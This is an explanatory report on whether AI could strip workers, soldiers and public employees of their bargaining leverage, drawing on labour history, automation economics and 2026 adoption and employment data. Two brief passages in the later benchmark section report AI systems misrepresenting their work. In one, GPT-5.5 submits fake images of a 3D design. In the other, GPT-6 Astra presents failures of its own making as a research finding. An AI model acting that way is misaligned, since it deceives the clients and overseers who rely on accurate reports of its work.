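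Spending is only a rough measure of how much a government depends on its staff, because a state can pay out pensions with few employees, while schools and hospitals need many. Still, the expansion of these services presumably gave teachers, nurses and clerks more leverage just as American blue-collar work was beginning to decline. Office machines did not prevent this, because for a long time they made clerks more productive instead of replacing them. Deming and colleagues cite research showing that new technology between 1940 and 1980 tended to complement clerical work while automating production work. But since 1990, the share of American jobs in secretarial work and in back-office tasks such as billing has fallen by more than half.

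### The joint decline since the 1970s

In the rich democracies, the sequence becomes much less tidy after about 1970. Workers, soldiers and public employees all seem to have lost ground within a few decades:

- **Workers.** Across the OECD, 33% of employees belonged to a union in 1975, according to Cazes, Garnero and colleagues. The figure was 15% in 2023/24, according to the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*. Collective agreements covered 47% of employees in 1985 but only 33.6% in 2023/24.
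- **Soldiers.** The United States ended conscription in 1973 and came to rely more on expensive weapons and less on large numbers of troops. Several European countries later ended conscription as well.
- **Public employees.** From the 1980s many governments cut services or paid private companies to run them.

Silver argued in a 2004 paper that the automation of war was freeing rich countries from dependence on their own citizens, and so reversing a long rise in workers' bargaining power. But she left open whether the military changes caused the decline in workers' rights or merely coincided with it.

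These losses are evidence that the three groups have sometimes lost leverage in the same period. Within individual countries, however, the dates are further apart than the averages suggest. Britain ended conscription in 1960, nearly two decades before its union membership peaked. American unions had been declining for about twenty years when the draft ended. Germany kept conscription until 2011. Sweden dropped it in 2010 and decided in 2017 to restore it, and more than 60% of Swedish employees still belong to a union. In most of these countries, one group had years in which it could have supported another, whether or not it did.

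The evidence of a decline in public administration is also mixed. British public spending was 43.0% of GDP in both 1980 and 1996, while French spending rose from 46.1% to 55.0%. These totals don't show contracting out, because a council that hires a company to collect rubbish still spends the money but no longer employs the collectors. Contracting out can weaken the staff considerably, since only 10.1% of private employees across 28 OECD countries belong to a union, compared with 41.3% of public employees. But the rubbish still needs collecting, and the contractor's drivers can refuse to do it.

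No single technology could explain why union membership fell in some countries and not others. Membership stayed roughly stable in Canada, Norway and South Korea, which adopted much the same computers and robots as their neighbours. It collapsed in Central and Eastern Europe after the end of central planning. Silver's *Workers of the World* (Jacobin, 2016) attributes labour's decline to employers automating production, but also to their moving it elsewhere and shifting their money from industry into finance, neither of which requires a new machine.

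Some declines in labour's power also reverse. Silver (2016) recalls in *Workers of the World* that observers in the mid-1920s feared technology had made the American labour movement obsolete, yet within about a decade strikes were blocking production across the country. But the present decline has already lasted about five times as long as that one, so the earlier recovery gives unions only limited reason to expect another.

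### What leverage remained, and why democracy survived

The losses of leverage after 1970 were partial as well as spread out. Once governments ended conscription, they no longer needed most young men to be willing to fight, but they still needed the soldiers they had. Individual volunteers may even have more leverage than conscripts did, because a trained helicopter mechanic is harder to replace than a conscript with a rifle. Everyone else has less leverage than under a draft, when an unpopular war affected millions of families and their resentment could spread through the ranks.

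Transport workers also kept much of their leverage. Early in 2003, railway and dock workers in several countries announced that they would not move military supplies for the invasion of Iraq, though Silver admits that they did not materially affect the course of events. Meanwhile, the US military was handing supply and maintenance work to private contractors, some of whom hired cheaper foreign staff, so it was replacing soldiers with other people as well as with machines.

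As technology changed, employers came to depend on better-paid workers. *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix, 2021) argues that each wave of technology made a different kind of worker essential: unskilled labourers in the first factories, semi-skilled and skilled workers on assembly lines, and highly educated employees after the arrival of the personal computer. Manufacturing fell from over a fifth of European employment in 1970 to under a tenth by the mid-2010s, but firms needed more engineers, analysts and managers. These employees can often bargain well individually, but they have less of a record of striking on behalf of others.

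In Boix's account, which does not depend on strikes, rich democracies survive because people accept an election defeat if they won't lose too much from it. The wealthy can tolerate higher taxes more easily in a rich country, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. Elections also push politicians to respond when a large group falls behind. In the decades after the Second World War, 75% of the countries in the richest fifth were democracies, compared with 9% of those in the poorest two-fifths.

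This is a serious alternative to the view that democracy rests on leverage, but events since 1970 don't show which is right. Both views predict that democracy would survive, since these countries were rich and their governments still depended on millions of workers, soldiers and officials. Weaker leverage does seem to have affected pay. According to Boix, American labour productivity doubled between 1975 and 2016 while median earnings stayed flat. Trade and a growing wage premium for education may explain part of that gap, but it is roughly what one would expect if workers had kept their votes and lost much of their bargaining power.

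### Landowners who stopped needing labour

Being needed can also be dangerous for workers, because it gives employers a reason to control them. A landowner who relies on many cheap workers has reason to fear a government that would educate them, protect them or let them leave. The political scientists David Samuels and Henry Thomson found that farm machinery reduced landowners' need to control labour, and so reduced their resistance to democracy.

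Cotton farming in the American South shows how this could work. *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (Alston and Ferrie, 1993) describes an unwritten bargain in which workers gave loyal service in return for non-wage benefits. Alston and Ferrie (1999) add that the most important benefit was protection from physical violence, which workers valued because they lacked civil rights. Government welfare would have given workers another source of support, so the large landowners used their political power to keep it out of the South. In Emerson's terms, this kept workers dependent by denying them an alternative. Once machines took over the cotton harvest in the 1950s, landowners had little economic reason to keep welfare out.

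The cotton workers' experience is hard to reconcile with Duvenaud's remark that life can only get so bad when you are needed. Landowners needed these workers badly, which gave them a motive to restrict the workers' rights. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse and survive the consequences. If they can't, an employer may find it cheaper to coerce them than to make concessions.

AI could remove the motive for coercion in the same way, but the South's experience is only partly reassuring. The civil rights movement was challenging the old order in the same years, so mechanisation was at most one cause of the change. Landowners also lost interest in farm labour while factories were hiring, and many former cotton workers left for cities where they could find work. The federal government still needed taxpayers and soldiers, and the wider economy could pay for the welfare programmes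 that landowners no longer opposed. If machines had replaced factory workers, soldiers and officials in the same decade, the people leaving the cotton fields would have had far fewer options.

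## How one technology can replace people in all three domains

Mechanical cotton pickers took over farm work but could not do the factory jobs that many former farmworkers moved into. General-purpose AI can replace people in more domains because desk work involves much the same tasks in a company, a ministry and an army. Physical work, legal authority and the use of force are harder to automate, and the people responsible for them may gain leverage as AI takes over related work.

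### The desk work that all three domains share

Consider an insurance company, a benefits agency and the headquarters of an army brigade. A claims handler reads about a burst pipe, checks the customer's policy and drafts a letter. A caseworker reads an application, checks the rules on eligibility and drafts a decision. A supply officer reads how much fuel each unit has left, checks the plan for the coming week and drafts an order. Much of their colleagues' work is similar too:

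| Task | Insurance company | Benefits agency | Brigade headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Claims and repair estimates | Applications and payslips | Unit reports and intelligence summaries |
| Drafting | Letters to customers | Decisions and replies to appeals | Orders and briefings |
| Planning | Visits by assessors | Interview schedules | Convoy routes and fuel deliveries |
| Coding | Pricing software | Eligibility software | Databases and mapping tools |
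| Checking | Signs of fraud | Payment errors | Conflicts between orders |

Older software needed a separate program for each of these jobs, and programmers could automate only what they could spell out as rules. Autor and Thompson explain in *Beyond Job Displacement* that this left much of the work to people, because we often cannot say how we do things such as making a convincing argument. Modern AI learns from examples instead. In their example, a medical program built to diagnose illnesses from ten variables would never pick up that an eleventh also matters. A machine-learning system can find the eleventh in the data. An organisation can therefore give its own manuals and records to a model that has already learned to read, write and plan.

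OpenAI advertises its GPT-6 Astra model for filling in online forms, updating customer records, drafting summaries, analysing data and testing software. An insurer, a benefits agency and a brigade headquarters all need most of these tasks done. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contrasts specialised tools with AI, which spans sectors such as finance, healthcare and defence. It argues that a collection of capable AI agents rivals a skilled workforce and so turns capital into labour.

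AI could greatly weaken a strike. An employer used to need replacements who already knew the work, and a town might have very few of them. With AI, the employer could run more copies of a model, but only if it was already using that model. An agency that first tried to connect AI to its records on the morning of a strike would probably not get far before the strike ended.

### Physical work, legal authority and force

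In December 2024, officers in Seoul held up a flight permission. Granting it was desk work that software could have done in seconds. Soldiers who refused to drag lawmakers out of a parliament would keep their leverage longer, until machines could use force in a crowded building.

All three domains depend on physical work to some extent. The insurer needs somebody to inspect the burst pipe, the agency needs people to maintain its building, and the brigade needs mechanics, drivers and cooks as well as infantry. A language model can't do this work itself, though it can, for example, tell a mechanic which part to replace.

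Legal authority matters most in the benefits agency. If the law says that only an authorised official may refuse a benefit, AI can prepare the refusal but an official must still sign it. This gives officials leverage that does not depend on their skill, but it may not protect many of them. A government that once needed a hundred caseworkers to prepare decisions could need only one compliant official to sign them. A legislature could also change the law in a week, but it could not legislate away technical limits, such as a robot's inability to repair a lorry.

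Mistakes are harder to reverse when using force than in desk work. An army cannot undo a shooting the way an insurer can later pay a claim it wrongly rejected. Its opponents will also try to fool its machines, with more skill and determination than most insurance customers would. Commanders therefore have reason to demand more reliability from an armed machine than from one that drafts supply orders, although a ruler who mainly wanted obedience might accept less.

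### What exposure measures and what it misses

Researchers often estimate AI's reach through exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Doing a task affects leverage differently from speeding it up, since a tool that helps a nurse write notes does not replace the nurse. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) separates the two on a scale from 0 to 3. A score of 1 means technology may help with a task but does not materially reduce the human work in it, a 2 means machines could take over a meaningful part while people remain central, and a 3 means machines could take over a large share. The scores also depend on cost, reliability and local conditions, so the same task can score differently in two countries.

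Estimates of exposure to AI are better for comparing private and public employers than for comparing either with armed forces. They usually score occupations instead of employers, so a payroll clerk has the same score in a company, a ministry and an army, and employers differ only in their mix of jobs. If desk jobs were 80% exposed and physical jobs 10%, an insurer with 90% of its staff at desks would average 73%, a benefits agency with 80% at desks would average 66%, and an army with 25% at desks would average about 28%. The army's average would be low even if its headquarters were as exposed as the insurer's. Real figures for soldiers are scarce, partly because O*NET, the US government database that many studies use for lists of tasks, does not describe the tasks of military-specific jobs such as infantry.

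Even a good exposure estimate can be a poor guide to leverage. Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks and inventory clerks, whose routine work computers could take over. Over about four decades, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%. Software took over the simple parts of accounting, such as filing and arithmetic, and left the difficult parts. In stockrooms, it took over the difficult parts, such as tracking and pricing, and left counting and stacking, which almost anyone could do. The accounting clerks who kept their jobs probably became harder to replace, while inventory clerks probably became easier to replace.

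The order of tasks also matters. Suppose two jobs each have eight steps and AI can do four of them, so both have an exposure of 50%. If those four steps come one after another in the middle of the job, the work changes hands twice. If they alternate with steps that need a person, it changes hands seven times, and each change takes time and may introduce errors. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) found that AI does less of a job when the steps exposed to it are scattered.

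### What models and robots could do in late 2026

The best models of late 2026 are close to expert level at much of the work people do on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. His standard leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, and he points out that computer tasks are only part of most jobs.

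Whole projects are harder for AI than single tasks. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The median project takes a professional 11.5 hours. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026. Only 218 projects had been tested by then, but the rate would still have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22. Part of the gain came from adding a second agent that inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for correction.

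Checking the results was hard to automate. AI reviewers overestimated one model's success rate almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its design, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. Many offices rely on people to catch such mistakes, so people who check work may keep their leverage longer than those who draft it.

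Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own employees' work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models met 65% of the standard for staff. The paper still counts this as a failure, because a manager would reject or revise every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The models did better on clearly defined work, and Epoch has handed over part of its basic chart-making to AI. A November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

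These results may understate how useful AI would be during a walkout. An employer can then accept letters that it would normally send back, so work below the usual standard might be good enough for a fortnight. But the people who normally find the mistakes may be on strike too.

The tests also cover some domains better than others. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe 206 tasks in areas such as finance, law and cybersecurity. They left out government on purpose because they expect AI to have more impact elsewhere. Evidence from private offices probably applies in part to a benefits agency, where the tasks are similar, but less to a headquarters during a battle.

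Robots lag well behind in work that requires people to move around and handle unfamiliar objects. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite Moravec's paradox, that tasks easy for humans tend to be hard for machines and the reverse. Millions of years of evolution improved our walking, dexterity and vision, but did very little for our chess. Robots do weld and paint cars, and one combine harvester replaces dozens of workers, but these machines do a narrow range of work in places suited to them. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, expects humanoid robots to affect employment later than office AI. This is a technology analyst's scenario, not a measurement, but it fits what current models can do.

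If general-purpose robots arrived, they could be as versatile as office AI. A robot that could climb stairs, open doors and carry heavy loads would be useful in a warehouse, a hospital and an infantry unit. Manual workers and soldiers could then lose leverage at the same time, even if office staff had lost theirs much earlier.

### Why partial automation can increase leverage

When machines can do only part of the work, the people who do the rest can become more important. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that limit total output "weak links". Their model assumes that doing plenty of one task cannot make up for doing too little of another. If an agency can assess ten times as many applications but has no more officials to approve them, most of the extra applications will wait for approval.

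A simple version with two equally weighted tasks is

Y = 1 / (0.5/x₁ + 0.5/x₂)

where Y is output, x₁ is the amount of assessment and x₂ the amount of approval. At first x₁ and x₂ are both 1, so output is 1. If half of the approving officials walk out, x₂ falls to 0.5 and output falls to 0.67, a loss of 33%.

Now suppose AI raises x₁ to 10 while people still do all the approving. Output rises to 1.82. If half of the officials walk out, output falls to 0.95, a loss of 48%. A complete walkout would stop all output with or without AI, but the agency would now lose 1.82 units instead of 1. The people who used to assess applications have lost their leverage, and those who approve them have gained some.

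The officials' position changes if AI can also approve applications. The table shows how much output the agency would lose in a complete walkout, with x₁ at 10, depending on how well AI can replace them:

| AI's performance at approval, relative to the officials | Output lost in a complete walkout |
|---|---|
| Cannot do it | 100% |
| 25% | 73% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 75% | 23% |
| 90% | 9% |

With a 90% substitute, officials who could once stop the agency could reduce its output by only 9%, even if the agency normally used no AI for approval.

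The size of these effects depends on how easily one task can make up for another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. A value of zero means that a shortage of one task cannot be offset. The example uses 0.5, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their baseline, which produces almost the same pattern. With 0.3, losing half of the officials would cut output by 38% before AI and by 50% after it, and a complete walkout with a 90% substitute would cut it by 10%. To support a low value, Jones and Tonetti cite estimates for capital and labour of about 0.3 to 0.7, which they treat as an upper limit. They also note that computers' share of US business income has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0% since about 2000, although computing power has grown enormously. If an abundant input could easily replace scarce ones, we would expect its share to have risen.

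Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that damage to one link in such a chain can be very harmful. His examples are attacks on the financial system or a virology lab, but a strike by the people who form the link could have much the same effect.

The quality of work can matter as much as the quantity. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Economists represent such work with an O-ring model, which multiplies the qualities of all the tasks together. The model is named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product requires ten tasks and each has a quality of 0.9, the result is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and making the last task perfect would add only 0.04. If machines do the other nine at 0.99, making the last task perfect would add 0.09, so a careful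 worker on that task becomes more than twice as valuable.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers can spend the time they save on their remaining tasks. If machines take over two of a worker's four tasks, the worker has twice as long for each of the other two. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that income from work can rise under partial automation, and that when tasks depend on one another, the usual exposure measures overstate how many workers AI will displace. The economist David Autor made a similar argument in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes: "tasks that cannot be substituted by automation are generally complemented by it."

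Higher pay or productivity does not always mean more collective power. If automation leaves ten specialists where there were a thousand clerks, the ten are easier to bribe, threaten or replace. But until AI can do their work, they could cause a great deal of disruption.

### How leverage could collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as machines take over a growing share of tasks. In the model, total wages first rise, because labour is scarce and automation makes it more productive. Wages then peak and fall, and from that point capital owners gain more than the economy as a whole. In an economy with ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that depend strongly on one another, workers' fortunes can change rapidly once automation passes a threshold.

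Labour income will not necessarily fall, even near full automation. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), it depends on the share of tasks that still need people and on how AI and other changes affect those people's productivity. If the share halves while the value of the remaining work doubles, labour income stays the same. It collapses if the share keeps shrinking faster than the value of the remaining work grows.

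Even if AI improves steadily, it could change a particular workplace suddenly. Gans and Goldfarb show that employers may have to automate several tasks together, so better machines may have little visible effect for years and then replace a whole group of workers. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches a task to machines when machines and people cost the same. Just before the switch, the firm would lose almost nothing by replacing the people, so demanding higher pay would only bring the switch forward. Workers would therefore lose their leverage in that task before the firm replaced them.

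The intermediate stage, in which people and machines work together, can be short. In chess, according to Autor and Thompson, teams of humans and computers briefly outperformed either alone, until computers improved enough to make the human partner unnecessary. An employer deciding whether to give in to a strike might therefore care more about how long it will need its staff than about how much it needs them now.

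For leverage to collapse in all three domains at once, AI would have to do enough of people's work in each that a walkout did the employer or ruler little harm, though it would not have to do all of it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) offers a way to think about how much is enough. It models bargaining between people and AI, or between people and whoever controls the AI if the AI has no goals of its own. Suppose people need 20% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, and that this share is also enough to keep them working. If the other side does not care about people and they cannot damage it, it gains from giving them that share in return for their work only while AI alone would be less than 80% as productive as AI working with people. In the agency example, AI that was 90% as good as officials at approval would keep about 91% of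 output without them, so the officials could not win such a deal.

Mohseni identifies two developments that would end AI's dependence on people: AI that can do all human work, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. Until then, the small group of people who make chips, build power lines or repair data centres could have leverage over companies, agencies and armies at the same time, even as AI removes other people's leverage, because all three would rely on the same machines.

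Whether the three domains lose leverage together also depends on whether the last obstacle to replacing people is the same in each. If that obstacle is unreliable checking in claims departments, benefits agencies and headquarters, one better model could make staff in all of them replaceable within a short time, provided their employers had adopted it. If agencies are waiting for a change in the law while armies are waiting for better robots, the losses could be years apart. Given what AI can do in late 2026, a shared loss is most plausible for office staff, including staff officers. Troops, mechanics and others who do physical work would probably keep their leverage for longer, and might gain some for a time.

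## How quickly private firms replace labour with AI

Before a private firm can do without its staff, it usually tries AI, then uses it regularly, then reorganises work around it. Between a fifth and just over half of firms used AI in 2026, depending on the country and the survey. Far fewer seem to have reorganised around it, and there is little evidence that many could do without their staff.

Workers lose their leverage only at the fourth stage, which is easy to confuse with job losses. An insurer has reached that stage if its software could handle every claim during a strike, even if it has never dismissed anyone. If it dismisses half its claims handlers and then falls behind with its letters, it has not reached the fourth stage and may need the remaining handlers more than before. In 2025 the Swedish payments company Klarna began hiring customer-service staff again after its chief executive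 conceded that cutting costs with AI had lowered quality.

### What delays each stage

Trying AI costs a firm almost nothing, and workers often try it on their own initiative. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations including accountants, office clerks and teachers. In workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one for work, but only about 7% did so daily. Where employers encouraged chatbot use and provided both chatbots and training, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily. Managers' support therefore seems to matter a good deal for regular use, although some may have invested in chatbots because their staff were already keen.

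Data is often the next obstacle. A claims handler can paste one letter into a chatbot, but a system that handles thousands of claims needs customers' policies, payments and earlier letters, which may be in separate databases or scanned files. Some of the information it needs may be unwritten and known only to experienced staff.

Reorganising work around AI takes longer than adopting it, because a firm has to change who does what. If staff use AI to draft documents faster but the approval process stays the same, more drafts wait for approval. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, which uses Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, found that factories adopting AI performed worse at first and better later. They also shed workers while performance was worse, so their falling headcount did not show that the new system worked.

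Unreliable AI may delay the fourth stage most. Suppose an insurer decides 1,000 claims a day, and a handler takes 30 minutes to decide one but only 10 to check a decision drafted by AI. Using AI drafts cuts the working hours to a third, but the insurer still depends on the people who check. If they walk out and the drafts go to customers unchecked, an error rate of 4% and an average cost of €1,500 per mistake would cost the insurer €60,000 a day. With an error rate of 0.4%, the cost would be €6,000. Better AI could remove most of the checkers' leverage before the insurer cut any of their jobs.

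Firms are also liable for what their software does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. EU data protection law restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that a machine makes alone. Such rules give firms a reason to keep a person in charge even where AI makes fewer mistakes than the person would. (Public agencies face many of the same delays, along with some of their own.)

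The cost of AI matters most to small firms, because much of it stays the same however many people AI replaces. If an insurer spends €500,000 connecting AI to its records and saves €20,000 a year per handler, it recovers the money in three months if it has 100 handlers, but in five years if it has five. Colajanni (2026) found in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* that small and medium-sized firms lagged behind larger ones in every country examined.

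### How many firms use AI

In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, which runs every two weeks, 19.8% were using AI as of 3 May 2026 (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The share was just over 21% for the second quarter as a whole, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper reported by TechInformed, a technology news site.

The trend is harder to measure because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. It now asks about use in "any of its business functions". According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms planned in early 2025 to be using AI within six months, and the actual rate roughly matched that by the end of June. By the end of the year it was about 18%, but some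 of the increase came from the new question. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that use had already risen by 68% in the year to September 2025, before the question changed.

Surveys in Europe give higher figures:

| Country and date | Firms covered | What counts as use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, early May 2026 | Employers of any size, except farms | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 19.8% |
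| Germany, 2026 | At least 10 employees | Any of several listed AI technologies | 37% (26% in 2025) |
| Finland, spring 2026 | At least 10 employees | Any of several listed AI technologies | 55% (38% in 2025) |

The German figure comes from Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) and the Finnish one from Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Both countries use a common EU questionnaire that lists technologies such as speech recognition, text generation and image recognition, and they count a firm as an AI user if it uses any of them. Their surveys also leave out the smallest firms, which use AI least, so the table does not show that German firms are ahead of American ones. In the United States, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. Growth within each European country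 is more informative, and gains of 11 and 17 percentage points in one year are large.

Firms that use AI may use it for very little. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to extra questions that the Census Bureau asked businesses between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks. Among firms that had replaced some tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. About 117,000 businesses responded, but they were only about 10% of those approached, which is a reason for caution.

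AI had led to job cuts in only 2% of firms. Cuts were more common in firms that used AI in more functions and invested in changing their operations. Once Bonney and colleagues accounted for both factors, the number of tasks workers used AI for made no clear difference. This fits the four stages, since reorganisation seems to predict job cuts much better than everyday use does. But the American and European surveys don't measure how long a firm could keep going if its staff stopped coming to work, which is what we most want to know about leverage.

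### What has happened to employment

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from data on young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a gap of 15% in July 2025.

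Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Firms created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Dismissals and departures among young workers fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. The employment declines were largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid.

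Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. Exposed occupations employ more graduates. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. Also controlling for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This could mean that something else has hurt young graduates, or that AI hurts them because it is good at what people learn at university. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some differences between the occupations predate ChatGPT.

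In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official records of pay and hours, then compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that had not. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen in Denmark too, but firms that encouraged chatbot use had not cut it more than other firms.

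That counts against the view that AI caused the fall, but doesn't rule it out. A firm might stop hiring junior staff because it expects to use AI later, or because rivals that already use it have taken its customers. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss both effects. The Danish records also end in December 2024, when AI was much less capable, and the American gap has widened since then.

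Newer studies are just as mixed. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026) reported that French firms' permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that total employment at heavy users of AI was no different from that at other firms. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) studied 154 million employment records in 41 countries and found that junior staff became a smaller share of the workforce at firms that adopted AI, mainly because the number of senior staff grew. Total employment at these firms may have grown slightly.

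Unemployment figures show even less effect from AI. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree in the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Their unemployment had not risen significantly from earlier summers, or relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but were not actively looking. This study and the payroll study could both be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a restaurant job is not unemployed.

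Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, found no statewide surge in unemployment benefit claims from occupations exposed to AI up to May 2026. Claims did rise among exposed graduates, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. In the September update, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations had fallen by 4% or 9%, depending on the measure of exposure. These data could easily miss a hiring freeze, since people who have never had a job generally cannot claim.

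If AI is causing the fall in junior hiring, its effect on leverage so far is probably small and uneven. People whom a firm never hires have no work to withdraw. Experienced employees may gain leverage for a while, because the firm has fewer people who could replace them. In the longer term, the firm will have trained fewer successors, so it will either depend heavily on an ageing group or have a strong reason to automate their work as well.

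### The labour share

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The International Business Times reported in December that it was 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That put 2026 on track to be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929.

Workers can gain leverage even as the labour share falls. Suppose a firm produces goods worth €100 million a year and pays its workers €60 million. It buys AI that doubles its output, and the workers' pay rises to €90 million. The labour share has fallen from 60% to 45%, but if the firm still can't run without its workers, a walkout now stops twice as much output. The share can also rise when workers are weak, because profits often fall faster than wages at the start of a recession.

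Another problem is that the figure counts chief executives' salaries as pay but leaves out the earnings of most self-employed people. The other half of gross domestic income includes some taxes and the wear on buildings and machines, as well as profits.

A fall in the labour share may also have little to do with AI. The Economic Policy Institute, which blames policy more than technology for workers' weaker position, points out that pay grew strongly in the late 1990s, when the internet was spreading quickly, because unemployment was low. Workers could presumably demand more when they could easily find another job. A record low in the labour share would therefore be weak evidence that AI is weakening workers, even if the timing matched perfectly.

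### The case that diffusion takes decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish three steps: researchers invent a method, developers turn it into useful products, and people and organisations slowly change to use those products. Rapid progress in the laboratory directly speeds up only the first step.

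One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the health-records company Epic sold to hospitals. It had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in real use it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Part of the problem was that it used antibiotic prescriptions to make its predictions, so some of them came after a doctor had already diagnosed sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms and regulators to be slow to trust AI wherever mistakes are dangerous, and think this caution is mostly justified.

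They also compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work, which also meant retraining workers and managing them differently. This took about forty years. On this view, an insurer that gives its claims handlers chatbots without reorganising their work would also gain little.

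In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn examined the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies.

Comin and Hobijn's 45-year average is less relevant to AI than it might seem, because it is an estimate of how long technologies took to arrive in a country, and it includes many poor countries that waited a very long time. The lag that matters for leverage is the time between AI being able to do a task and a firm relying on it. People in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release, so its lag was close to zero by Comin and Hobijn's measure, but that doesn't show how long firms will take to depend on it. Comin's later work with Martí Mestieri suggests that a technology can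 arrive quickly and still take a long time to matter. They found that the gap between rich and poor countries in when technologies arrive had narrowed, while the gap in how intensively people use them had widened.

### Evidence that AI is spreading faster

Workers have taken up AI chatbots faster than any earlier technology, according to research that Humlum and Vestergaard cite. One reason is that office workers already had computers and internet connections, so a firm could give a chatbot to 10,000 employees in a week. Electrification was slower because it required power stations, cables and new motors.

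Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counts of users exaggerate how much people use AI, and the figures partly support this. In early 2026, 43% of American workers said they used AI in their jobs, but only 5.2% of all working hours involved it, according to St. Louis Fed data reported by TechInformed. If users work average hours, they use AI for about 12% of their working time, or nearly five hours in a 40-hour week. That is a lot for a product barely three years old, but AI is still far from doing most users' jobs.

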